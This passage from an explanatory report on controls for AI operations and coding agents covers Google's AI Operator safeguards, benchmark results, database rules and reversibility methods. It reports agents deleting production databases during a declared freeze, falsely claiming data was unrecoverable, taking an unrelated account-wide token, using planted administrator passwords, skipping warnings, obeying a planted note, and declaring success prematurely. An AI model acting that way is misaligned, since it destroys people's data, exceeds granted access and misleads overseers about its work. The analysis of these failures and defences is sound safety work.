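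Google treats the move from L2 to L3 as the critical step because nobody reviews an L3 agent's decisions before they reach production. To reach L3, an agent needs a sustained, statistically significant success rate on the type of incident it will handle. Google tests its agents every night on recent real incidents. A language model grades the agent's reasoning, but fixed rules grade the proposed action, which must match the recorded answer exactly. An agent that suggests "roll back" without naming the right program and version gets no credit.

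The answers themselves may be wrong, because software labels many of the incidents and engineers verify only some. If 5% of the answers were wrong, an agent that was right 99% of the time would appear to be right only about 94% of the time. Google uses the verified answers to estimate and correct for this error. Engineers provide these answers when they close an incident, by accepting, editing or rejecting a description of their work drafted by software. This takes little effort, but the experiments on approval prompts suggest that busy people will accept some drafts they should have corrected.

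The nightly tests measure whether an agent would have done what the engineers did. They can't show what a different action would have caused, because nobody took it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say what success rate Google requires, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the tests are.

### From alert to repair

Suppose a shopping service starts returning errors in one of Google's cells, which are separate groups of servers. AI Operator receives the alert and runs several investigations at once, reading logs, checking recent releases and inspecting the programs that depend on the service. It concludes that only that cell is affected and proposes draining it, which means sending its traffic elsewhere.

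AI Operator has to choose a tool for the drain from an approved catalog and can't write its own script. The safety service turns that choice into an exact plan, then performs a dry run, which predicts the drain's effects without changing anything. It checks that the action relates to an open incident, that nobody else is making a conflicting change, such as draining the next cell, and that the other cells have enough spare capacity. Without that capacity, a drain could overload healthy servers, as happened in Microsoft's November outage.

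The service also scores the risk based on the time of day, other incidents, releases in progress and the remaining error budget. A drain that is harmless at night may be dangerous at the regional peak. If the score is low and the incident is minor, the service drains the cell. If the score is too high or production looks abnormal, it downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval.

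Afterwards the safety service checks that the drain took effect, and AI Operator waits for the alert to clear. If the alert persists, AI Operator investigates again. If it can't find the cause, it hands the incident to an engineer with all its findings.

The safety service can withdraw an agent's autonomy for a single request before anything goes wrong, which an error budget can't do. But it then leaves the riskiest decisions to an engineer in the middle of an outage, who has little time to review them.

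The checks also don't test whether an action will help, so the safety service can only limit the damage from a wrong diagnosis. If AI Operator had picked the wrong cell, the drain might still have passed every check, because there was an open incident, enough capacity and no conflict. Users would have kept seeing errors until somebody found the right cell.

### Identities, limits and the pause button

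Google gives each agent its own identity, separate from any engineer's, and grants it permissions only when it needs them. This lets Google reserve some actions for people and trace every automated action to a particular agent. At AWS, by contrast, Kiro was using an operator's permissions when it deleted a live environment.

Rate limits stop an agent stuck in a loop from repeating an action hundreds of times. Google also requires that no single tool be able to take down production, whoever uses it, so the same limits protect against a careless engineer or an agent that has followed instructions hidden in a log file.

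If these controls fail, engineers can use a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 autonomy from all agents at once.

Most of these controls have precedents in the four older traditions:

- **ITIL:** The open-incident check requires a documented reason for each change, and the check for conflicts does the work of a change board's calendar. L3 resembles a standard change, except that AI Operator chooses the action instead of following a set procedure. The Red Button can impose a change freeze on agents alone.
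- **Database administration:** Separate identities and temporary permissions apply the principle of least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the access its task needs.
- **Continuous deployment:** The nightly tests decide whether a new version of an agent is fit for release, much as automated tests do for other software.
- **SRE:** The risk score includes the error budget.

### What Google has measured

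Google reports two reductions in the average time to mitigate an incident, both from tools that help engineers. The first came from software that suggested a likely cause and ways to verify it. In an A/B test, these suggestions cut the average time by 10%. If the example company from earlier shortened its repairs by 10%, its expected loss would fall from $120,000 a month to $108,000.

The second tool builds a dashboard for each incident from the relevant measurements, past incidents and instructions. It cut average mitigation time by about 44% "for supported incidents." Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't describe an A/B test for this figure. The dashboards rely on more than a hundred automated checks that product teams wrote, possibly for the faults they already understood best. The overall effect also depends on how many incidents the dashboards support. If those incidents made up a quarter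 of all mitigation time, the total would fall by 11%, about the same as the reduction from the suggested causes.

AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents, but the white paper doesn't report how many it acted alone in, or how often its independent actions were wrong or harmful. It describes one case in which the agent misdiagnosed the problem and failed to mitigate it. A language model then criticized the agent's reasoning and filed a bug report proposing an improvement.

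The missing error rate matters even though AI Operator acts alone only in minor incidents, because acting without approval saves less money in those. Suppose a minor incident costs $2,000 an hour and skipping approval shortens it by half an hour, saving $1,000. If a wrong action could cause a $300,000 outage, autonomy would save money overall only if fewer than one action in 300 caused one. In an incident that costs $30,000 an hour, the same half hour would save $15,000, and the limit would be one in 20. Limiting autonomy to minor incidents therefore makes sense only if wrong actions also do little damage. If Google's tools capped the damage at $10,000, one wrong action in ten would be tolerable even in the minor incident.

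### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon sells a comparable product, AWS DevOps Agent, which investigates an incident and writes a plan for mitigating it. In a design that AWS publishes for customers, Kiro uses the plan to write a fix in a code repository, and a developer must approve the change before it reaches the live system. This is safer than the arrangement in December 2025, when Kiro worked directly on the live system.

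Kiro's instructions in this design limit it to editing three files, forbid it to add or delete any, and tell it to change nothing if the plan is ambiguous. Instructions are weaker than technical limits because a model might not follow them. Separate software enforces some of the rules by counting the changed files and checking for protected ones. The developer still has to judge whether the fix is right, and even a three-line edit can do serious harm if it changes how the system sets up a database.

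AWS says customers and partners who tried DevOps Agent before its release reported up to 75% shorter recovery times and 94% accuracy in finding root causes. AWS gives no sample size or method. Traversal's *ORCA-Bench*, a summary of a public test the company helped create, reports that the best models found the root cause only 25% of the time. That test used 1,079 cases from a system with 19 services. The customers' incidents may have been easier, or the customers may have judged answers less strictly.

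Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent lets customers choose how much it may do. By default it can only read, and its actions need approval, according to Microsoft's *Manage Agent Permissions and Resources*. Customers can also let it restart programs or add capacity directly. In November 2026 Microsoft gave the agent its own identity, according to the company's *azure sre agent* page. When the agent works in a customer's AWS account, the AWS log records its activity under the same name for every investigation, so an auditor could see which agent acted but would need other records to find out which incident it was working on.

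Microsoft's published results are larger than Google's but harder to interpret. Microsoft's announcement *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (August 2026) says the agent had processed more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services and resolved "up to 50%" without human intervention. In March, Microsoft had put the number of incidents mitigated at just over 35,000. Half of 1.5 million would be more than 20 times that number, five months later. The agent's use may have grown very quickly, or the later figure may include alerts that needed no repair. Microsoft's claims about time saved also vary, from more than 20,000 engineering hours a month in the March announcement to more than 50,000 hours over nine months in another post. None of these announcements gives an error rate.

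### Three tests on live systems

Independent tests give a better idea of how often such agents fail. Three had agents repair running software: Clark, Su and colleagues' *SREGym* (2026), Tian, Bai and colleagues' *SRE-Marathon* (2026) and Fu, Drabla and colleagues' *Incident-Arena* (2026).

| Test | What goes wrong | Time allowed | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym | One incident at a time, 90 in all | 30 minutes | A correct diagnosis; a healthy system afterwards | 72.6% diagnosed, 78.5% mitigated |
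| SRE-Marathon | About 60 overlapping faults in an hour | 4 to 12 minutes per fault | Grouping the alerts, naming the cause, repairing it | 41.3 points out of 100 |
| Incident-Arena | One broken application at a time, 20 tasks | One hour | A lasting recovery without forbidden changes | 64.3% |

SREGym's results are a large improvement on earlier ones, although the test problems differ. In March, *From Chaos to Confidence* (Arora and Bhavya, 2025) reported that models resolved only 13.8% of IBM's test scenarios. SREGym's two best figures come from different agents, and no agent both diagnosed and mitigated more than 60.7% of the incidents.

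Agents often fixed problems they had misdiagnosed. Claude Code succeeded in 84% of the cases it diagnosed correctly and 54% of those it got wrong. Sometimes it noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else, but sometimes a standard remedy such as a restart happened to work. A restart can also clear an alert without fixing the defect. Clark and colleagues note that a script that just kept restarting programs could pass 8 of 18 repair problems in an older test this way. AI Operator also treats a cleared alert as the end of an incident, so Google could mistake a cleared alert for a fix in live use.

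Agents did much worse on unfamiliar failures. Claude Code diagnosed and fixed 61% of the problems that SREGym took from older tests but only 28% of those involving new kinds of failure. In one of the new problems, a disk was returning occasional errors, but the agents blamed the application and none proposed checking the disk. The percentages are rough, because there were only 13 problems with new kinds of failure, and Claude Code's score on them rose to 49% when the researchers added unrelated disturbances that should have made them harder. Still, the drop supports Google's decision to let agents act alone only in well-defined situations.

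### Sixty faults in an hour

SRE-Marathon tests whether an agent can keep a service running while new faults keep arriving. About six faults are active at any moment, and the agent gets a turn every two minutes. It has to work out which alerts in a stream belong together. For each fault, the agent earns a third of a point for matching it to its alerts, a third for naming the exact cause and a third for repairing it, in that order. The final score is the average, scaled to 100.

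The best score, 41.3, came almost entirely from the first two steps. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. The agent ORBIT scored 25.6 without attempting any repair. The second-best method scored 33.5 without AI, using a fixed table that matched each type of alert to one action, such as a restart or a rollback. The top-scoring method also used fixed rules to group the alerts, but used a language model for the diagnosis and the repair plan.

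These scores probably understate what agents can do in ordinary operations. The test removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, and a later repair doesn't count. Tian and colleagues also chose two inexpensive models and acknowledge that neither was the most capable available. In shorter runs, where faults stayed until the end, one of the agents repaired 50% of the faults when there were five and 18% when there were ten. It repaired 0.6% in the full test. The shorter runs differed in other ways too, so the number of faults may not explain the whole decline.

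Besides being slow, the agents usually applied the wrong remedy when they acted, although they usually reached the right service. One agent took 46 actions, 44 of them aimed at faults that nobody repaired. Google's safety service would probably have allowed many of these actions, since an ineffective restart can still be safe.

It is less clear whether the agents helped or harmed users. The fixed table left users 11% worse off than if nobody had acted, and one AI method left them 50% worse off. Another method appeared to leave them 24% worse off, even though it made only five changes in three runs. Either those five changes did a lot of damage, or the measure varies a lot between runs.

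### Correct fixes that still failed

Incident-Arena, from October 2026, used newer models and stricter checks. Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials across ten models. After the agent reports that it has finished, the test keeps traffic running for three minutes, restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent changed only what it was allowed to. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score.

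Agents changed a setting they had no permission to change in 448 trials, or about 15%. Google's paper has no comparable figure, although these agents ran without Google's safety service. In most of these trials, the agent changed a part of the system that wasn't broken, which a catalog of approved tools might have prevented. In 57 others, it changed the right setting by too much, which a catalog would prevent only if it also limited the values.

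Agents often had less trouble finding the fix than applying it safely and confirming that it had worked. They took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 trials they carried out every step of the reference solution, but 41% of those trials failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog of requests remained. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, sometimes by making further changes after the correct fix. In one common case, the agent repaired a limit on database connections and then raised it too far.

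Among the eight models with five settings for reasoning effort, the pass rate rose only from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost more than doubled. The results support combining fixed rules about when to stop, such as AI Operator's required wait after each action, with a check under real traffic.

Databases may be a particularly weak area for agents. Fu and colleagues cite a 2026 test called DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method.

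## Database administration rules and the agents that deleted data

Database administrators became the most cautious of the four groups because their mistakes are the hardest to undo. A company can replace a broken release with the previous one, but its data changes every minute, and the newest records may exist only in the live database. Rolling back a program also doesn't restore the records that the faulty version overwrote or deleted.

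In 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts code for software teams, accidentally wiped the company's main database. Customers' code survived because GitLab stored it elsewhere. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the company could use that code to rebuild projects created during the hours for which data was lost, but could not recover the bug reports and discussions attached to them.

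### Six rules

Administrators limit what each account can do. Under least privilege, the account that a shopping site uses can add and change orders but can't drop (delete) a whole table. This limits the damage from a bug or a stolen password. Administrators also keep test and production databases separate, with different passwords, so that a command meant for test data can't affect real customers. Before anyone runs a destructive command, a second person reads it and checks the name of the server, because the person typing may not notice that a correct command is about to run on the wrong one.

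Backups have to be stored where the accounts with access to the data can't reach them, or one mistake can destroy both. A replica, a second server that continuously copies the first, is no substitute because it normally copies deletions too. Administrators also practice restoring from their backups, since a backup job can fail unnoticed for months.

Engineers make schema changes, which alter the structure of the tables, in reversible stages. To split a column of full names into first and last names, for example, they add two new columns, have the program write to both the old and the new ones, copy the existing names across, and then switch the program to reading the new columns. They delete the old column weeks later. Until then, they can return to the previous version of the program without losing a name. Replacing the column in one step would break the previous version.

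Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested two of these rules with scripted mistakes, such as dropping a table or changing every row, on four common database programs. Without preparation, 68 of the 80 mistakes permanently destroyed protected data. With the minimum backup each program's documentation describes, none did. But the backups were fresh, so the test didn't measure the work a company loses between its last backup and the mistake.

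Least privilege was less effective. On the three programs that have user accounts, it stopped all 12 dropped-table mistakes but only three of 12 mass deletions and none of six mass updates. An account that handles orders has to be able to delete and change rows, and the database can't distinguish a mistaken deletion from an intended one.

### GitLab's missing backups

On the evening of January 31, 2017, spam and a background job overloaded GitLab's database, and its replica fell too far behind to catch up. To restart the replica, engineers had to empty its data directory and copy everything again from the main server. The copying tool seemed to hang because it was waiting for the main server. This is normal, but GitLab's instructions didn't mention it. At about 11:30 p.m. UTC, an engineer who suspected that leftover files were the problem tried to empty the replica's directory again, but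 emptied the main server's by mistake. The engineer noticed within a second or two, but only about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB remained, according to GitLab's first report.

GitLab had several other copies, or thought it had:

| Copy | What engineers found |
|---|---|
| Replica | Empty, because they had just wiped it |
| Daily backup file | Missing, because the backup program was the wrong version for the database and stopped with an error |
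| Cloud provider's disk snapshots | Never turned on for the database servers |
| Daily copy for the test system | Almost 24 hours old |
| Extra copy for the test system | About six hours old |

The backup program had been emailing its errors, but the receiving mail server rejected the messages. Nobody was responsible for testing whether the backups worked. GitLab restored the database from the extra copy, which an engineer happened to make that afternoon for an unrelated experiment. Copying it back from slow disks took about 18 hours. Customers lost roughly six hours of changes, including at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

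GitLab then began taking copies every hour, which cuts the average loss from 12 hours of data to 30 minutes. It also planned to automate restore tests and assign an owner for data durability. It worked on a way to test and reverse schema changes before they reached production. It put less effort into blocking dangerous commands, because blocking one command still leaves many other ways to lose data.

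### Replit and the declared freeze

Replit lets people build and run software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with it. He declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. According to SaaStr's account, he warned it 11 times in capital letters.

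The agent had write access to the app's only database. Lemkin had assumed that the preview and live versions used separate databases. During the freeze, some of the agent's queries returned no results, and it ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked." A language model generates such explanations after the fact, so they are weak evidence of why it acted.

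The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. But Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes, as The Stack pointed out. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could restore in minutes.

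Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent, according to Fortune (2025). According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. The agent's schema changes reach production only after the user approves them and publishes the app, and the user can try them on a copy first. Approving the wrong change can still delete live data. Publishing can remove a column or table that still contains data, although Replit flags changes that could do so. It also drops the data in a renamed column unless the user confirms that the change is a rename.

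### DataTalks.Club and the restored state file

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he recounts using Claude Code on February 26, 2026, to move a different website to AWS. He managed his servers with Terraform, a tool that builds cloud infrastructure from a written description and records what it has built in a "state file." Grigorev combined the new site with the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, against Claude Code's advice to keep them separate.

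Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the Terraform state file on the old one. With no record of the existing servers, Terraform started building everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped Terraform, and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the old state file so the agent could compare the new resources with the existing ones.

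The agent unpacked the old file and replaced the current one with it. It then proposed running Terraform's "destroy" command, arguing that this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one at a time. Grigorev found that logical and didn't stop it. The command removes everything listed in the state file, which now included the live course platform. At about 11 p.m. it deleted the servers, the network, the automated backups and the database, which held two and a half years of students' work.

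Fortune traced the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake only produced the duplicates. The deletion happened after the missing record had come back. Grigorev knew the tool well enough to teach it, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, and he was watching when the agent proposed the command. He approved it without knowing that the agent had switched the files, so he couldn't see what effect it would have.

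AWS support found a backup that customers can't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev now keeps extra backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, software also restores AWS's automated backup to a new database and runs a query on it. He has turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested.

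### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working on a routine task in the test environment. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* reports that the agent ran into login details that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

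To do this, the agent needed a token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole Railway account. The agent sent one deletion request, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held both the production database and its backups.

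The next morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its clients reconstruct the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, and that Crane announced the recovery on April 27.

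Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted. Railway disputes this. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens were available, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. On either account, PocketOS could easily have created a token without knowing what it allowed.

Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but it carried out deletions made through its API immediately. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so the same delay would have saved the database. Railway has since added the delay to its API and now also delays the deletion of backups.

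### The three incidents compared

| | SaaStr (Replit) | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS (Railway) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission held | Write access to the app's only database | Power to delete the whole platform through Terraform | A token for the whole hosting account |
| Instruction given | Change nothing without permission | Delete only the duplicates | Do a routine test task; rules against destructive commands |
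| Main rules missing | Separate test and production databases | Separate backups; rehearsed restores | Least privilege; separate backups |
| What came back | The database | The database, after 24 hours | The database, apparently in full, within about three days |
| How | Replit's rollback feature | A hidden backup at AWS | Recovery by Railway |
| What changed | Agent can't write to the production database | Independent backups, nightly restore test, no agent-run Terraform commands | 48-hour delay on deletions by programs |

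Kaya and colleagues observe that in each case the instructions failed and the data survived in a layer the agent couldn't reach. Only SaaStr recovered its data through a feature meant for customers. Grigorev didn't know that AWS had another copy, and Crane waited more than 30 hours without learning whether Railway could recover anything. Both got their data back from copies that their own recovery plans didn't include, as GitLab did in 2017.

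### A freeze in a prompt and a freeze in the database

Lemkin's freeze was text in the agent's session. The agent could take it into account, misread it or give it less weight than the task, but the freeze didn't change its access to the database. On July 20, two days after he reported the deletion, Lemkin tried to freeze the code again, and the agent violated the freeze within seconds. He concluded that tools like Replit had "no way to enforce a code freeze."

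Even an agent that respects a freeze in 99.9% of its actions has an 86% chance of breaking it at least once in 2,000 actions, if its lapses are independent.

To enforce a freeze, an administrator could withdraw the agent's write permission on Friday and restore it on Monday. The database would then refuse every change the agent attempted, whatever the agent had read or concluded. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, states the principle as "Authority, not instruction, defines blast radius." For the live app to keep recording new orders during the freeze, the agent would need its own account, which Kiro lacked at AWS.

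The database tool maker Prisma notes that when a warning stops an unattended command, the error message often names the option that skips the warning, and an agent trying to finish its task may use that option. In one case Prisma cites, a request to change one field ended with 87 dropped tables because a settings file pointed at the production database.

Permissions protect data only if the agent can't obtain better ones. PocketOS's agent found a stronger token, and Kaya and colleagues saw the same behavior when they gave small language models nine database programs to use. The researchers had planted an administrator's password in one of the tables. The models found it in 106 of the trials with restricted accounts and used it in 24, mostly to make a change that the task required but their own account didn't allow. In a task where they never found the password, they guessed at administrator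 accounts in 127 of 288 trials, but every guess failed.

A restriction also has to cover the operations that destroy data. On Valkey, a database that keeps its data in memory, the models destroyed original records in 48 of 432 trials with full access, nearly always with commands that wipe a whole database. Under a restricted account without those commands, they destroyed none. On PostgreSQL, losses occurred in 21 of 432 trials with either account. About half of the full-access losses came from a planted support note with instructions for AI assistants to delete canceled orders, and the restricted account could still delete orders. When PostgreSQL blocked a model from emptying a table with one command, the model sometimes deleted the rows instead.

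The same experiment supports keeping backups separate from the data. In 215 of the 392 full-access trials with permanent losses, the model destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table, which was stored next to the original. In most of those trials, the model had followed its instructions literally, because the task was to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the list left out the backup. The models were all small enough to run on a laptop. A stronger model might make fewer such mistakes but might also be better at finding passwords.

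Very tight permissions also have a drawback. Jarmak cites one organization's report that agents with too little access made decisions from incomplete information. Jarmak proposes letting agents read widely but write narrowly, with permission for one named change that expires afterwards. This limits the data an agent can destroy, but it could still leak anything it can read, so sensitive records need read limits as well.

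### What three publicized cases can show

All three incidents happened to small organizations whose founders wrote about them publicly. They show how an agent can delete a production database, but estimating how often this happens would also require counting the agents that have access to production databases and do no harm.

Some of the harmless cases closely resemble the disasters. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team of three developers who had turned off approval prompts and whose agents could reach production databases. Two of the agents dropped production tables, but these were temporary tables that the developers had made and planned to rebuild, so nothing was lost and the company didn't treat the commands as security incidents. A collection of published accidents would omit this team, although its agents had enough access to cause one.

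Kaya and colleagues' experiments don't supply the missing rate either, because most of their tasks contained a deliberate trap. Larger companies may have fewer accidents of this kind, since they are more likely to employ database administrators. They may also publicize fewer of the accidents they do have. AWS is a large company, and the Kiro incident there became public through unnamed employees.

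The cases in which data was recovered may be just as unrepresentative. Crane complained publicly to Railway's chief executive, and Grigorev paid for faster support. A founder who lost everything might never write about it. People also repeat early reports after they have been corrected. In August 2026, Jarmak described a production database that an agent had deleted in nine seconds, and said nobody could recover the backups. This appears to be the PocketOS case, in which Railway had restored the data four months earlier.

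A company can decide on the cheaper rules without knowing the rate. Suppose a separately stored backup costs $1,200 a year and would prevent a $2 million loss. It pays for itself if the chance of a deletion that only this backup could repair exceeds 0.06% a year, or about one in 1,700. The case for having a second person read every destructive command is less certain, because that takes staff time every day and Grigorev's example suggests that the reader may miss the problem.

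A company can also test whether its own agent could delete its data. In a test copy of the system with the same permissions, an engineer can try to delete the database and then its backups, using the agent's account and any password or token the agent could find. If both attempts succeed, the company has the same weakness PocketOS had, however rare such deletions turn out to be.

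## Making agent actions reversible

Restoring a backup returns a whole database to an earlier moment, which also erases everything other people have done since. To undo a single piece of work, databases use a transaction, which is a group of changes that either all take effect or all get discarded. Several research groups are trying to give AI agents something similar, so that a company could let an agent act and then reverse its mistakes.

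### A bank transfer

A customer moves $100 from a savings account to a checking account at the same bank. The database has to subtract $100 from one balance and add it to the other, and if the server crashes between the two steps, the money disappears. To prevent this, the bank's program marks the two changes as one transaction. The database writes the old and new balances to a log, then adds a "commit" record once both changes are ready. After a crash, it reads the log. If it finds the commit record, it makes sure both changes are in place. Otherwise, it restores the old balances. Until the commit, the database also stops other programs from relying on the half-finished transfer.

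This works because one database controls both balances, finishes the change within milliseconds and can hide it until it is done. An agent's task often has none of these advantages. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that a single task may edit files, add rows to a database and call a web service, each of which keeps old versions in its own way or not at all. The task may take hours, and a company can't lock its customers' records for that long. Some actions, such as sending an email, take effect on computers the company doesn't control.

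The goal defined in *Agentic Transaction* (2026) is that an agent's task commits only if it meets its required conditions, and that software otherwise rolls back or compensates for its effects. No existing method achieves this for every kind of action.

### Dry runs and branches

The simplest precaution is a dry run, like the one Google's safety service performs before AI Operator acts. A dry run changes nothing, but it predicts only the effects that the tool can calculate. For example, it may confirm that a program's new settings are valid without revealing that the program will crash when it loads them. The system can also change between the dry run and the real run.

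A branch gives the agent a copy of the database to work on. The copy needs little extra storage because it shares all its data with the original at first and stores only what the agent changes. The agent makes its changes on the branch and tests them, then either merges the branch into the live database or discards it.

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent adding loyalty tiers to a shop's customer table. The agent creates one branch of the database to add the column and a second, from the first, to fill in each customer's tier. Tests show that nearly every customer is in the lowest tier. The agent returns to the first branch, creates a third with better thresholds, and merges that one when its tests pass, so the live database never contains the wrong tiers.

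But a branch protects only the database. If the agent had also emailed customers about their tiers, discarding the branch would not unsend the emails. Merging the branch is also harder if customers have kept buying things since it was created. BranchBench leaves out this problem by assuming nobody else is using the database.

Current products also perform poorly with large numbers of branches. Ang and colleagues found that Neon took 25 times as long as its competitor Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch between branches. Dolt's reads, however, became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. In a 1,000-step search described in *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), Neon completed 3% of the steps before reaching its limit on simultaneous branches, and Dolt's PostgreSQL version completed 17% in two hours. *Git4Data* (2026) reports better results for a newer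 design. When 1,000 agents each created a branch at once, branching added almost no overhead, and the main bottleneck was the computing power the agents shared.

These tests assume that agents will try hundreds of alternatives. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) predicts this for tasks such as finding a new crew for a delayed flight, where each option may involve dozens of updates. A company whose agent prepares one database change at a time needs only a few branches, which the existing products were designed to handle.

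### Undo logs

An undo log lets an agent work on the live system. STRATUS, an agent system that repairs cloud services, uses one as follows, according to Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*:

1. It scores how bad the outage is, using a weighted sum of alerts, broken service guarantees and lost capacity.
2. It runs up to 20 commands. For each one that changes something, it saves the previous state on top of a stack.
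3. It scores the system again. If the score is no worse, it keeps the changes. If the score is worse, it takes the saved states off the stack, newest first, and restores each one.

Changes need to be undone newest first. If the agent changed a setting from A to B and then from B to C, undoing the oldest change first would leave the setting at B instead of A. STRATUS also rejects any command it can't undo or replaces it with one it can, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

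Chen and colleagues prove that an attempted repair never leaves the outage worse than it was at the start. The proof assumes that undo works perfectly, which they concede isn't always achievable, and it doesn't cover what happens during the attempt. In one of their examples, a bad repair raises the severity score from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15, so users would still have experienced the worse outage.

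Undo made a large difference in the main STRATUS experiment, which used 13 simulated outages and the older model GPT-4o. STRATUS fixed nine outages when it could undo a failed repair before retrying, three when it retried without undoing, and two when it had only one attempt. Failed repairs evidently made the outages harder to fix. STRATUS solved half of a second set of 18 problems, but in eight problems it relied on restarts that cleared the fault only because of a quirk in the test.

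STRATUS lets only one agent make changes at a time, because restoring an old value can erase someone else's work. If a shop has ten jackets in stock and an agent wrongly records a sale, the count falls to nine. A real sale then reduces it to eight. Restoring the original count of ten would erase the real sale, whereas adding one to the current count gives the correct nine.

### Sagas

Adding the jacket back is a compensating action, a new change that cancels the effect of an earlier one. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem built a method on this idea in 1987 and called it the saga. A saga divides a long job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and pairs each step Tᵢ with a compensating action Cᵢ. Each step takes effect immediately, so nothing has to stay locked for hours. If step Tⱼ fails, the software runs Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁.

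*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to agents. If an agent has booked a flight, a hotel and a train but can't book the second hotel, the software cancels the train, then the first hotel, then the flight.

Compensating actions, such as cancelling a booking, give a weaker guarantee than a database transaction. A hotel may keep a cancellation fee, and other people can see each booking before the software cancels it. A compensating action can also fail, so companies need to rehearse these actions as they rehearse restoring backups. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends testing rollback procedures. It also recommends identifying irreversible actions before the agent can take them.

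Chang and Geng tested their system on scheduling puzzles, such as getting a family home for Thanksgiving dinner, so their results provide little evidence about reversing actions on real services. But when a traffic alert disrupted a plan, the model DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to the airport at 1 p.m., although under the original schedule he had already arrived there. This error supports keeping the record of actions outside the model, because an agent that loses track of what has already happened can't be relied on to reverse it.

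### Holding back what can't be undone

The only way to compensate for a sent email is to send another. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses software that sorts an agent's actions by how reversible they are. The software runs reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the task fails. It holds irreversible ones in a queue until the rest of the task has succeeded. The agent is told that its email is queued and carries on working.

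To test this, the researchers ran 500 tasks that failed or were abandoned, each with an email that should never have gone out:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restoring the agent's saved state and rerunning the task | 200 |
| Holding the email until the task commits | 0 |
| Holding, but with the email mislabeled | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older techniques also sent no wrong emails once programmers had set them up for this purpose, so the benefit comes from holding the email, whichever technique a company uses. The last row shows how much the results depend on labeling each tool correctly.

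Holding was less of an advantage for ordinary faults. On 30 simulated retail tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix finished 17 cleanly, and restoring the saved state and rerunning finished 16. The other methods each finished at most two.

An agent can't hold an email until commit if it needs the reply to continue. Holding also can't make two irreversible actions all-or-nothing, because the first may succeed and the second fail. Mohammadi and colleagues say only the outside services could prevent this, by agreeing on a shared commit procedure.

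### A refund that fails at the third step

A customer returns an $80 jacket. The shop's agent has three things to do, and the third one fails.

| Step | Action | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund $80 through a payment company | Cancel the refund if it is still pending; otherwise ask the customer for the money |
| 2 | Change the order's status to "refunded" | Change it back |
| 3 | Email the customer | Not possible |

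If the mail server rejects the message, a saga would change the status back and then cancel the refund. The shop's records would be consistent, but the shop would still owe the customer $80. It makes more sense to keep the refund and send the email again. *Tracking State Footprints* lists as an open question whether to roll back a half-finished task or let an agent repair it.

If the mail server doesn't respond, the agent can't tell whether the email went out. Canceling the refund is then riskier, because the customer may already have read that the money is coming. Under Atomix's approach, the software would commit the refund and the new status before releasing the email. If the email then failed, it would be retried or reported, and the refund would remain in place. If the status update failed, the software would cancel the refund and discard the email.

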